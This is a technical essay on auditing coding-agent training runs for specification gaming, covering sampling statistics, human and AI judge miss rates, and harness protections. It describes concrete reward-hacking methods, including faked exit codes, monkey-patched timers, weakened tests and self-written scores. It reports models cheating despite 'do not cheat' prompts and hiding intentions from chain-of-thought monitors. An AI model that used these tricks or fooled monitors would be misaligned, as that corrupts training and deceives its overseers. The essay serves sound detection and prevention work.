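In financial auditing, the PCAOB distinguishes sampling risk, which shrinks as the sample grows, from nonsampling risk, which does not. Its standard, in the wording that applies until 15 December 2026, says that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a misstatement, either by using the wrong procedure or by failing to recognise the error. In its example, asking customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books will not reliably reveal debts that the company left out, however many customers reply.

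Some reviewers may never recognise a form of gaming, even when the average sensitivity is well above zero. Suppose half of all reviewers recognise a form of measurement gaming 60% of the time, and the other half never do because they don't know when the harness starts its timer. The average sensitivity is 30%, so the formula gives 998 episodes at a prevalence of 1%. If the team gives all 998 to one randomly chosen reviewer, its chance of catching the gaming is only about 50%, because the result depends almost entirely on which kind of reviewer it picked. If it divides them among many reviewers, the chance is close to 95% again. Using a single AI judge carries the same risk as using one reviewer, because any blind spot the judge has applies to every episode.

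Some gaming is visible only as a pattern across many episodes. The IAEA normally tests each item separately. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* examines inspections that also test the measured differences across a whole group of items, because such a test detects small losses better. Similarly, Composer's broken tool calls were a sign of gaming because they clustered on hard tasks. The formula for n does not apply to such patterns, because it treats each episode as a separate chance to detect gaming.

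### Several episodes from one task

Attempts at the same task are often similar. If a task has an exploitable flaw, several of the eight attempts in Mehta and colleagues' training method may exploit it, so a reviewer who has read one attempt learns less from the other seven.

Survey statisticians account for this with the design effect, the factor by which a clustered sample must grow to be as informative as an independent one:

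design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of episodes the team reads per task. The correlation ρ (rho) is 0 if episodes from the same task are no more alike than any others, and 1 if each task's episodes are either all gamed or all honest. If the team reads all eight attempts at each task and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 4.5, and the team must read 1,346 episodes instead of 299.

The design effect describes the precision of an estimated rate, so it is only a rough guide to the chance of finding one case. For clustered pests, NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling* describes a beta-binomial method, which lets the rate vary between clusters. With the same correlation, a beta-binomial calculation gives 110 tasks, or 880 episodes. That is well below 1,346 but still about three times what an independent sample would need.

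A team can avoid most of this extra reading by sampling individual episodes at random from the whole run, or by reading only one attempt per task. With the first method, the formula for n holds for that run no matter how the gaming is clustered, because every episode is equally likely to be chosen.

Clustering matters again when the team wants to draw conclusions about tasks outside the run. The 5,543 episodes in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* cover 183 tasks, or about 30 per task. If the correlation between episodes of the same task were even 0.1, all 5,543 would provide only as much evidence about other tasks as about 1,400 independent episodes.

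Mohl and colleagues treat transcripts as independent and suggest that the resulting confidence intervals may be too cautious when a benchmark's tasks are highly correlated. That is plausible if a shared template gives every task the same flaw, since one transcript may then reveal it. But if only some tasks have the flaw, ignoring the correlation makes the intervals too narrow.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows the effect by simulating eight equally good systems on 40 software repositories with ten tasks each. When all 400 tasks were treated as independent, the analysis found in 18.8% of the simulations a difference that did not exist. Treating each repository as one cluster reduced this to 3.5%.

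### Estimating how common a form is

Measuring the rate of a form takes more reading than finding one case. If reviewers make no errors, the sample needed to estimate a prevalence p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

For a prevalence of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, this gives 1,522 episodes, about five times the 299 needed to find one case. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 200 transcripts for estimating a rate. They calculate that this gives a margin of less than five percentage points if the true rate is below 10%, and about eight points if it is 40%, which is enough to tell a common flaw from an occasional one. At a true rate of 1%, however, and with the 80% sensitivity they assume, 200 transcripts give a margin of about 1.5 points, which is more than the rate itself.

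Reviewers' errors also bias the estimate. Misses make gaming look rarer than it is, and false alarms make it look more common. If the team knows both error rates, it can use the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

For the AI judge's flag rate of 10.7%, the corrected rate is 0.7%/70%, or 1%, which matches the true rate. If s and f are equal, the judge flags honest and gamed episodes at the same rate, so the formula divides by zero and can't give an estimate.

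When gaming is rare, a small error in the judge's assumed false alarm rate can cause a large error in the corrected estimate. Suppose the team measured a false alarm rate of 10% on one model's transcripts, then used the judge on a new model that games equally often but whose honest transcripts the judge flags 12% of the time. The overall flag rate rises to 12.7%, and the correction turns this into an apparent prevalence of 3.8%, nearly four times the true figure.

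Ameur and colleagues studied this problem in estimates of agents' success rates, where the same correction applies. They tested the correction on a partly simulated benchmark of four agents. Even with exact average error rates, it was off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Their alternative has people label a random sample of episodes and uses those labels to correct predictions for the rest. Its largest bias was below 0.3 percentage points. This method requires more human work but does not depend on the judge making the same errors on every agent's transcripts.

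Measuring sensitivity takes the most reading. Mohl and colleagues advise basing an estimate on about 100 confirmed cases. To find that many, people would have to screen about 1,000 random transcripts at a prevalence of 10%, and about 10,000 at 1%. Mohl and colleagues prioritized transcripts their scanners had flagged and still struggled to reach 100. Auditors are therefore likely to know least about sensitivity when gaming is rare, which is also when the formula requires the most reading.

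### Matching the method to the defect

Nuclear inspectors plan for several sizes of defect at once. The IAEA distinguishes gross defects, in which all or most of an item's declared material is missing, from partial defects, in which some fraction remains, and bias defects, in which only a small fraction is missing. According to NEI Magazine, a trade publication, inspectors look for gross defects by counting items. They look for partial defects by weighing items or measuring their radiation, which is accurate to within 1 to 10%, and for bias defects by sending samples to a laboratory, which is accurate to within 0.1 to 1%.

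The IAEA also separates the chance of selecting a defective item from the chance of identifying it as defective, as the formula for n separates p from s. In a nested plan, inspectors divide the sample among two or three methods and use the most precise one only as much as they need to reach the required level of detection.

*Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) works through an example with 2,500 fuel assemblies, each containing 96 fuel pins and 2 kg of plutonium. Inspectors have to detect the loss of 8 kg, the approximate amount that could make a nuclear explosive. They have three instruments, each of which always detects defects above a certain size and never detects smaller ones. The last column gives the smallest plan with a 90% chance of detection, however someone removes the plutonium.

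| Instrument | Smallest defect it detects | Time per assembly | Assemblies to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple light viewer | All pins missing | 3 seconds | 172 |
| Digital light viewer | 30% of pins missing | 1 minute | 543 |
| Gamma-ray scanner | One pin missing | 7 minutes | 379 |

The plan takes about 53 hours, 83% of it on the gamma-ray scanner. Checking more assemblies with the viewers would not reduce the scanner time, because the viewers cannot detect small defects. Someone who takes 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies stays below the digital viewer's threshold, and only the scanner can find the loss.

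An audit of AI episodes can follow the same plan by comparing files in every episode, reading the logs of a larger sample and running new tests on a smaller one. But nuclear theft differs from specification gaming because the thief needs a certain amount of material. To collect 8 kg of plutonium, a thief can empty four assemblies or take a single pin from each of 384. A thief who takes less from each assembly must tamper with more of them, so the defects that are hardest to see are also the most numerous. Specification gaming has no such total to reach, so a form can be both subtle and rare. Auditors then need to read many episodes, each of which takes a long time.

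## How often human and AI reviewers miss gaming

The calculations so far use assumed sensitivities, although the amount of reading required depends heavily on them. In studies of how much people and AI judges miss, the results range from almost nothing to nearly everything. Most of the measurements on people come from medical journals and code review, so an auditor has to decide how much of each result applies to gaming.

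### How to measure a miss rate

Experimenters usually measure how often reviewers miss faults by planting known faults in ordinary material, giving it to reviewers who don't know where the faults are, and counting the catches. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted cases, their measured sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%. At a prevalence of 1%, an auditor would have to read 534 episodes at the low end of that range, or 369 at the high end, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one case.

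Checking only the episodes that a judge has flagged, without planting known cases, shows how many of the flags are right but not how many gamed episodes the judge missed. Suppose a run contains 100 gamed episodes, 60 blatant and 40 subtle, and the judge flags 57 of the blatant ones and four of the subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 61%, but people who review only the flags will think it missed nothing, because they will confirm the 61 cases it caught and never see the other 39.

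Adding a second detector may not solve the problem. If the team searches the transcripts for suspicious commands, it might find 50 of the blatant cases and none of the subtle ones. The judge would catch about 95% of those 50, because the search and the judge detect the same kinds of cases. Reading a random sample of unflagged episodes as well would fix this, but it is slow. If the run has 10,000 episodes, the judge's 39 misses are among more than 9,000 unflagged ones, and someone would have to read roughly 250 episodes to find each miss.

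Another approach is to set tasks that nobody can pass honestly. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), the tests contradict the written instructions. Any solution that passes must have violated the instructions, so the experimenters know which episodes contain cheating without asking a reviewer.

### People looking for errors in papers

In a 1998 trial, Godlee and two colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses, or 25%. According to *The Peer Review Process*, nobody spotted more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference.

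Ten years later, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported a larger trial with 607 reviewers at the medical journal *BMJ*. Each reviewer received three papers, each containing nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the errors. Some reviewers were trained between papers, but the training helped only slightly. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of such training and likewise concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

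Some reviewers were evidently much better than others at noticing errors. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of noticing each error, it would be about 1.4. This variation is another reason to divide a sample among several people.

Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper reported more errors than those who did not. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had noticed that the paper's randomisation was biased, compared with less than 40% of the others. These results count against the objection that reviewers look less perceptive than they are because they have no reason to list other errors after finding a fatal flaw.

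*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the unplanted reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. This evidence gives little support to the idea that planted errors are unnaturally hard to see.

Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an experiment in which 68% of reviewers did not notice that a paper's conclusions did not follow from its results. Of the errors in the journal studies, this one is the most like gaming, because gaming also produces a reported success that the work does not support.

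Still, auditors have an easier task than journal reviewers in one respect. They usually look for one kind of misconduct and need to recognise it only once per episode, whereas journal reviewers have to consider everything that could be wrong with a paper. Studies of code review show how much a narrow focus helps.

### People looking for faults in code

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, mostly working developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The change had two versions, each with one security flaw. One inserted user input directly into a database query, a mistake that appears in textbooks. The other let employees buy a negative number of holiday days, so the program paid them instead of charging them.

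Both flaws come from a failure to check input and are equally simple to fix, but 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the textbook flaw, while only 14 of 66 (21%) found the negative holidays. The two groups were about equally good at finding an ordinary bug that the experimenters had also planted, so a difference in effort probably doesn't explain the gap. The textbook flaw has a recognisable form, whereas finding the other requires a reviewer to ask what the number means and what would happen if it fell below zero.

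Specification gaming varies in the same way. Reviewers can spot a line that makes a test always pass just by reading it, but they have to think about other inputs to spot a rule that happens to work on the test inputs. The experiment suggests that people could recognise the blatant kind about three times as often as the subtler kind, even in a short piece of code. That ratio is only a rough guide because the experiment used one example of each flaw.

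In a second experiment, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (*Less is More*, 2022) tested how instructions affect what reviewers find. They gave 150 people a 160-line change with two security flaws. The change wrote private information to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The table shows the share of reviewers who found each flaw under each set of instructions.

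| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security problems, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security problems, with a 7-item checklist fitted to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

One added instruction greatly improved detection. For gaming that occurs in 1% of episodes, raising sensitivity from 3% to 46% would cut the required sample from about 10,000 episodes to about 650. The two checklists added no significant improvement, even though both included items that pointed to the planted flaws. Reviewers who missed a flaw often said they lacked the knowledge or had overlooked the code, and a checklist doesn't necessarily fix either problem. The only uninstructed reviewer who found the log flaw worked at a bank that regularly warned staff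 about this kind of leak.

An AI company's general code reviewers are therefore a poor substitute for auditors who know they are looking for gaming. But even the reviewers who knew what to look for missed between a third and a half of the flaws in 160 lines, and an agent's transcript may be a thousand times longer.

### Rare cases and persuasive ones

Every reviewer in these experiments received material that contained a fault, but an auditor may read 100 honest episodes for each gamed one. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A likely reason is that people who almost always answer "no" learn to stop searching sooner.

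Reading a transcript is very different from glancing at an image, so the effect may not be the same size. If it were, a sensitivity of 46% would fall to about 35%. A team could counter the effect by adding known gamed episodes to each reviewer's pile. Reviewers would then see gaming often enough to stay alert, and the team could measure their sensitivity on its own transcripts.

Planted faults also differ from gaming by trained models because training may have made the models' results look convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to judge whether the models' answers were correct. People accepted wrong programs as correct about 18 percentage points more often after this training, and wrong answers to reading questions about 24 points more often, although the models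 had not become better at either task. This finding is most relevant to test overfitting, where the solution looks like a real attempt. It is less relevant to an edited test script, because a file comparison shows the edit however convincing the explanation is.

The best evidence on how well people detect gaming by reading transcripts comes from TRACE, the set of 517 transcripts that three engineers labelled. Deshpande and colleagues report that people did well on both mechanical exploits and exploits that depend on context. However, the engineers reviewed the transcripts before they entered the dataset and rejected about 19%. A hack that the engineers could not see was unlikely to end up in TRACE with the right label, so human results on TRACE probably overstate how well people would do on unfiltered episodes.

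The engineers also rated how long each transcript took to assess on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 meant a few minutes, 3 about 15 minutes, 4 at least half an hour and 5 more than an hour. The average rating was 2.5, so a typical review took between a few minutes and 15 minutes for transcripts that averaged 26 messages. Coding episodes with hundreds of tool calls would take longer, so the earlier figure of half an hour per episode is still reasonable for reviewers who skim.

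### AI judges do worse on long agent transcripts

Quan and colleagues tested six inexpensive language models as judges on about 5,000 transcripts, roughly half of which contained gaming. For each transcript, each judge gave a probability that the user would want it flagged, and 50% or more counted as a flag. The two best judges were correct about 93% of the time.

They did much worse on two of the six data sources, TRACE and MALT (METR's collection of agent transcripts), both of which contain long exchanges with tool calls. The next table separates these two from the other four. Its figures are calculated from the published accuracies, false alarm rates and differences between sources, and from the number of gamed transcripts in each source. Rounding could shift them by about a point.

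| Judge | Sensitivity, other sources | Sensitivity, MALT and TRACE | False alarms, other sources | False alarms, MALT and TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 94% | 70% | 2% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 94% | 66% | 2% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% | 65% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 84% | 56% | 7% | 4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 88% | 73% | 42% | 7% |

The four stronger judges missed 6 to 16% of the gaming in the simpler sources and 30 to 44% in MALT and TRACE. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest judge overall, caught the most gaming in the agent transcripts. A team choosing its judge by overall score would have rejected GPT-5 Nano because of false alarms on material that looks nothing like a coding agent's work.

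Quan and colleagues caution that the sources differ in many ways besides length, including the kinds of gaming they contain and how people verified the labels. They also excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, about a quarter of MALT. If length is part of the problem, judges would probably have missed even more gaming in the excluded transcripts.

Judges also did worse on larger tasks and longer transcripts in two other comparisons. In *ImpossibleBench*, AI judges caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems, but only 42 to 65% on tasks in whole software projects. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labelled transcripts from web agents. Three judges recognised 84 to 88% of successful attempts among the shortest third of transcripts, but only 18 to 48% among the longest.

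The AgentRewardBench figures concern whether the agent succeeded at its task, so they show judges overlooking success, not gaming. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they warn that it does not prove that length causes the misses. Longer transcripts tend to come from harder tasks, including in *ImpossibleBench*. Whether length or difficulty is the cause matters less to an auditor than to someone trying to build a better judge, because coding agents' episodes are both long and difficult. For these episodes, a sensitivity of around 65% is a more realistic starting point than 90%.

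### Which forms judges recognise

Quan and colleagues also break down accuracy by type of gaming. The four stronger judges were right 98 to 100% of the time on reward tampering, 79 to 92% on evaluation gaming (which includes hard-coding), and 54 to 72% on exploits of the environment, such as changing a time limit.

In the tampering test, even the least accurate of the four judges made only about six mistakes on 334 transcripts, half of them gamed, so none can have missed more than about 4% of the tampering. This gives limited support to the idea that scorer tampering is the easiest form to detect, because all 334 transcripts come from one arithmetic game. The model wrote both a solution and a test file, and always cheated by removing the same check from the test file. The judges have therefore shown only that they can spot one trick in short transcripts. They might do much worse on a real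 software project, where an agent edits dozens of files for good reasons.

The low scores on environment exploits are also uncertain, because there were at most 43 examples. A judge that was right on 31 of 43 (72%) has a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 83%. Most of these examples come from MALT and TRACE, so the data don't show whether this type of gaming is hard to recognise or the transcripts are hard to read.

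Deshpande and colleagues tested whether an AI judge that had correctly flagged a transcript could also name the type of hack. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges scored about 0.6 to 0.95 on mechanical types, such as modified tests and code aimed at particular test cases, but between 0 and 0.4 on types that depend on context, including information leakage and tool abuse. Those two are the nearest equivalents of answer retrieval, which suggests that answer retrieval may be harder for AI judges to recognise than hard-coding. However, a judge can flag an episode for the wrong reason, and in an audit a person would then read it. Poor naming wastes that person's time but doesn't necessarily mean that the judge missed the case.

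### Why TRACE's headline score is not a miss rate

The best judge in TRACE, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single transcripts and 63% when it compared several at once. These scores are macro F1, so the 45% does not mean that it missed 55% of the gaming. An F1 score combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with sensitivity, and is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 score for gamed transcripts and the F1 score for honest ones.

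Very different judges can get the same macro F1. On TRACE's 268 gamed and 249 honest transcripts, a judge that never raised a false alarm would score 45% if it caught only about 12% of the gaming. A judge that caught 95% would get the same score if it wrongly flagged nearly nine in ten honest transcripts. An auditor cannot tell from the published scores alone which kind of judge GPT-5.2 was. Deshpande and colleagues give more detail for Claude Opus 4.5, which flagged very few transcripts, all of them gamed.

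A macro F1 of 45% is remarkably low, since a judge that tossed a coin would score about 50%. It is also hard to reconcile with the results of Quan and colleagues, whose cheaper judges read the same transcripts. One of those judges, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, was right on 82.5% of MALT and TRACE combined, so it must have been right on at least 68% of TRACE even if it made no mistakes on MALT. A macro F1 of 45% is possible only with an accuracy of about 57% or less.

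The prompts may explain the gap. Quan and colleagues asked each judge how likely it was that the user would want a transcript flagged, which encourages a judge to flag anything suspicious. Deshpande and colleagues, in their published prompt, asked the judge to compare transcripts and identify outliers. This request makes little sense when there is only one transcript, and it could have made judges reluctant to flag anything. If so, part of the improvement from 45% to 63% came from giving the judges a task that matched their instructions. Either way, the wording of a prompt can change a judge's miss rate as much as the choice of model does, so a team that changes the prompt has to measure the miss rate again.

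Comparison itself probably helps, since a judge can measure gamed work against the honest work beside it. Judges named the type of hack more accurately when 90% of the work in a group was honest than when 25% was. Training produces suitable groups automatically, because the model attempts each task several times. But if most attempts use the same exploit, the judge has little honest work for comparison, and the exploit may look like the normal way to do the task.

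### Why judges let gaming pass

Deshpande and colleagues read 34 transcripts for each judge to find where its reasoning went wrong. Judges often deferred to the user in the transcript. If that user missed the hack and accepted the work, the judge would treat the acceptance as agreement to the hack and label the episode honest.

Judges made a similar mistake when the agent was open about what it had done. For example, an agent might remark that its code was inefficient, and the judge would treat this as evidence of good faith. In a summary for general readers, Deshpande and colleagues also list an agent's false assurances among the things that can influence a judge. Judges tended to dismiss badly built solutions as poor engineering rather than gaming, even when given a more explicit prompt.

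A judge can miss gaming if it assesses whether the agent was honest or the user was satisfied, instead of whether the agent earned its score. An agent can fully disclose that it hard-coded an answer and still receive a score it didn't earn. User approval should be a smaller source of error during training, when there is usually no user, but the transcript still includes the agent's own account of its work, which can mislead the judge.

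Quan and colleagues deleted the model's reasoning from transcripts, leaving only its visible actions, to test whether judges would detect gaming better without it. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a random gamed transcript a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Deleting the reasoning raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, a small judge, but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.95 for Qwen 3.5 Flash, a stronger one. The reasoning apparently distracted the weaker judge but gave the stronger one useful evidence, perhaps because models sometimes state that they are going to cheat.

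When judges succeeded, they usually quoted the exact lines of code and worked out what those lines would do. One correctly observed that a test would always pass because it compared two identical values. They also considered whether the agent could have had a legitimate reason for what it did. A person would read a suspicious transcript in much the same way. A team can write these steps into the judge's prompt, though these studies didn't measure how much that would help.

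### Second opinions

Using several judges probably does little to reduce misses, even when the judges come from different companies. In TRACE, the three best judges each came from a different company, yet they agreed with one another on 90.9% of transcripts, about as often as a single judge agreed with itself across three runs (90.1%). The judges therefore probably missed mostly the same cases.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can make a judge more consistent but worse at catching subtle gaming, which is where an audit most needs help. Ameur and colleagues point out that the vote moves the judge's accuracy on each transcript further from 50%, in whichever direction it already leaned. If a judge has a 70% chance of recognising the gaming in a blatant episode, a majority of three runs raises that to 78%, but a 30% chance on a subtle episode falls to 22%.

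To find rare cases, it works better to flag an episode if any of the three runs flags it. This raises the chance of catching the subtle episode from 30% to 66%, but it also produces more false alarms. If each run has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a given honest episode, three runs together have a 14% chance.

### What judges save, and what people still have to do

Quan and colleagues spent less than $5 to run one AI judge over all of their transcripts, or under a tenth of a cent each. Deshpande and colleagues paid their engineers $20 an hour, so a half-hour review costs $10, about 10,000 times as much. Longer transcripts and stronger models would make a judge considerably more expensive, but still far cheaper than a human reader. When an audit uses a judge, the main expense is checking the transcripts it flags.

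METR's judge for transcripts from OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 16.7% of gamed transcripts and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest ones. If 1% of episodes contain gaming, a team needs to run such a judge on 359 episodes for a 95% chance of flagging at least one gamed episode. The judge will raise about 19 flags, which take people roughly ten hours to check at half an hour each. Working through random episodes at the same pace, reviewers who never missed gaming would need 150 hours for the same chance of finding a gamed episode. These savings depend on the judge performing as well on the team's transcripts as it did on GPT-5's.

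When few episodes are gamed, false alarms affect the workload more than misses do. On MALT and TRACE, Qwen 3.5 Flash had slightly higher sensitivity than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (70% against 66%) but raised about eight times as many false alarms. At a prevalence of 1%, a team would have to check about 44 of Qwen's flags for a 95% chance of finding a gamed episode, compared with about nine of Gemini's. Gemini would have to judge slightly more episodes, but that costs almost nothing.

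The holiday-program experiment suggests that a person who opens a gamed episode may not recognise the gaming even after a judge has flagged it, and these figures do not allow for that. After the first review, Braz and colleagues told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying where or what kind, and let them look again. Of the 80 people who had missed it, 60 still did not find it. Counting both attempts, 59% of participants found the vulnerability in their version.

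If people confirm only 59% of the gamed episodes that METR's judge flags, the team has to check about 33 flags instead of 19, which takes about 16 hours. A reviewer who can't see the problem will also record a correct flag as a false alarm, making the judge appear less reliable than it is. Each flag should therefore include the suspicious lines or commands and the reason for suspicion, so that the reviewer has a specific claim to check. Quan and colleagues tested a related arrangement in which a model first copies out the suspicious passages and a judge then reads only those. With Qwen 3.5 Flash in both roles, AUROC fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. When the weaker GPT-5 Nano chose the passages, it fell to 0.88, because the judge never received some of the evidence. A human reviewer who reads only the lines the judge quotes can likewise miss evidence that the judge left out.

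## Tampering with the scoring program

Reviewers' alertness matters less for detecting tampering with the scoring program than for detecting other gaming. The agent has to change something in or around the program, and a computer can check every episode for many of those changes. Which changes it should check for depends on what the program relies on to compute the score.

### What the harness trusts

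Many harnesses for Python code use pytest, a standard testing tool. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* explains that pytest both runs the agent's code and loads files the agent has written. The agent's code therefore shares a process and its memory with the test program, and can alter almost anything in that process.

For example, a solution can fake a pass through the exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system when it ends. Zero conventionally means success, so a test program should return zero only if every test passes. But a solution that runs in the same process can end it early and return zero itself. A harness that checks only the exit code then records a pass, although the tests never finished. The table lists this and other weak points.

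| What the harness trusts | How a false pass arises | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| A test file or script | The agent weakens the test | Restoring the original before scoring |
| The exit code | The solution ends the process early and returns zero | Requiring an answer to every test |
| The equality check | The solution returns an object that counts as equal to anything | Converting both answers to text before comparing them |
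| The clock | The solution replaces the function that reads the time | Timing the solution from another process |
| A grading function in the same process | The solution swaps it for one that always approves | Grading in another process |
| A file that holds the score | The agent writes its own score there | Taking the score directly from the grading program |

Agents often exploit more than one weak point together. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) traced 419 exploits step by step through transcripts from three public benchmarks. In the two most common sequences, an agent first gained control of files or settings that the harness relied on. It then either supplied a false score (24 exploits) or caused a failure that the harness treated as a pass (21).

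### Known incidents and how they came to light

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues described tampering during training at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Shortcuts that ended tests early spread across many tasks. The models often stated their plans in their chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. In one excerpt that Rogero quotes, a model planned to make a checking function always return true. In another, the model noticed that the tests only called the main function and checked its return value, so it decided to report success immediately whenever the input was empty. An AI monitor can search these notes for such plans, but when developers made a monitor part of the training signal, models could learn to hide their intentions and keep hacking.

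In June 2025, METR reported unusually high rates of reward hacking on RE-Bench, its set of research engineering tasks, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*. Thaman (2026) reports in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that the cases involving OpenAI's o3 included exploits of timing and measurement. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) identifies the technique on RE-Bench as monkey-patching, which means replacing part of a program while it runs. A model can raise its score this way by replacing a timer or a grading function, without editing a file.

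METR found its cases by monitoring the models' chain of thought with simple methods. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the models knew users would not want this behaviour and cheated anyway. Adding instructions to the prompt made little difference. In METR's results, which Rogero reproduces, the models reward hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt. The rate was also 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with a request to use only the methods the designer probably intended. None of the four added instructions brought it below 70%.

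Thaman's benchmark gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could solve honestly but that also offered shortcuts. The software logged every command and compared protected files with their originals, so it could detect tampering without a human reader. In Thaman's reconstructed example, an agent has to make a matrix calculation four times faster. The agent opens the benchmark script, cuts the number of repetitions from ten to two and adds 50 milliseconds to the original program's time. It reports a speed-up of 5.1 times, nearly all of which comes from its changes to the script.

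METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) catalogues 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue, and METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or report.

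### How much a monitor gains from the reasoning

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how much an AI judge depends on a model's reasoning. They collected 3,632 transcripts of successful hacks and 2,352 of ordinary solutions. The judge read three versions of each hack, and the researchers compared how many it caught in each version at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| What the judge could read | Share of hacks caught |
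|---|---|
| Actions and full reasoning | 82% |
| Actions and reasoning, with mentions of hacking removed | 62% |
| Actions and their results only | 44% |

The judge therefore caught almost twice as many hacks with the reasoning as without it. The gap might be smaller in ordinary training, because the prompts in this experiment told the agents to look for ways around the tests, so they had little reason to hide what they were doing. Thaman found that models with visible reasoning explicitly stated a rationale in only 72% of their exploits, so a monitor that relies on such statements would miss the rest.

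The 44% may also be too low for tampering. Most of the hacks were of other kinds, and the largest group was solutions that passed the tests but contained no real logic. Only 428 transcripts involved replaced or altered system programs, and 236 involved false timers, counters or scores. (A transcript could belong to several groups.) Removing mentions of hacking hurt detection most for hacks that, unlike an edited timer, closely resembled honest work. Quan and colleagues' stronger judges missed at most about 4% of tampering, although they were tested only on short transcripts of one repeated trick.

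### Checks that run on every episode

An automatic check avoids much of this uncertainty because it compares files and scores instead of interpreting a transcript. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, compares the hash of its grading program with that of the published release. It also records warning signs, such as altered system packages or a score file that existed before grading began. Before grading, it stops any process the agent has left running, because such a process could change a file after the comparison.

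Read-only files prevent an agent from making some of these changes. Rescoring in a clean copy of the environment protects against more of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes transferring only the agent's submitted patch (its changes to the project's code) to a separate environment and running the tests there, which left behind any altered clock or test program. An AI judge then examined the submissions that passed, and those it considered successful hacks earned no reward.

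Zheng and colleagues estimated that a separate scoring environment would have protected 82 to 95% of the vulnerable tasks they studied from each of four kinds of exploit, including false scores and changes to trusted files. Read-only task files would have protected only a third of the tasks vulnerable to changes in trusted files or settings. In Thaman's experiment, four protections together, including grading outside the agent's environment, reduced the share of runs with any kind of exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed about as many tasks as before.

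Clean rescoring can detect tampering as well as prevent it. If a solution passes in the agent's environment but fails in the clean copy, something in the agent's environment may have produced a false pass. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an experiment that tracked this kind of gap during training, using about 750 programming problems with both exploitable and secure scorers. Many of the gaps came from honest solutions with bugs that some exploitable scorers missed because they tested too little. Running the same tests both times would avoid this problem, because a weak test would affect both scores equally. Tests that pass or fail at random would still cause some false alarms.

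These checks need little or no reading time. The automatic part of Zheng and colleagues' system took less than two minutes per run and used no AI model. At two minutes each, checking 10,000 episodes would take 333 hours of computer time, compared with 5,000 hours for people to read them. A team can spread the computer time over many machines.

Sampling is then needed only to test the check. Suppose three reviewers spend a week reading 210 random episodes that the check did not flag, and that they recognise 82% of tampering. If they find none, they can conclude only that fewer than 1.7% of unflagged episodes were tampered with. Tampering might be rarer than that even without a check, so finding none is weak evidence that the check works.

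Thaman's validation has the same limitation. A manual review confirmed exploits in 47 of 50 flagged runs and found none in 50 unflagged ones. But 50 clean runs are compatible with exploits in up to 5.8% of all unflagged runs. Since the overall exploit rate was 6.5%, the rules could have missed nearly half of the exploits without the review revealing it.

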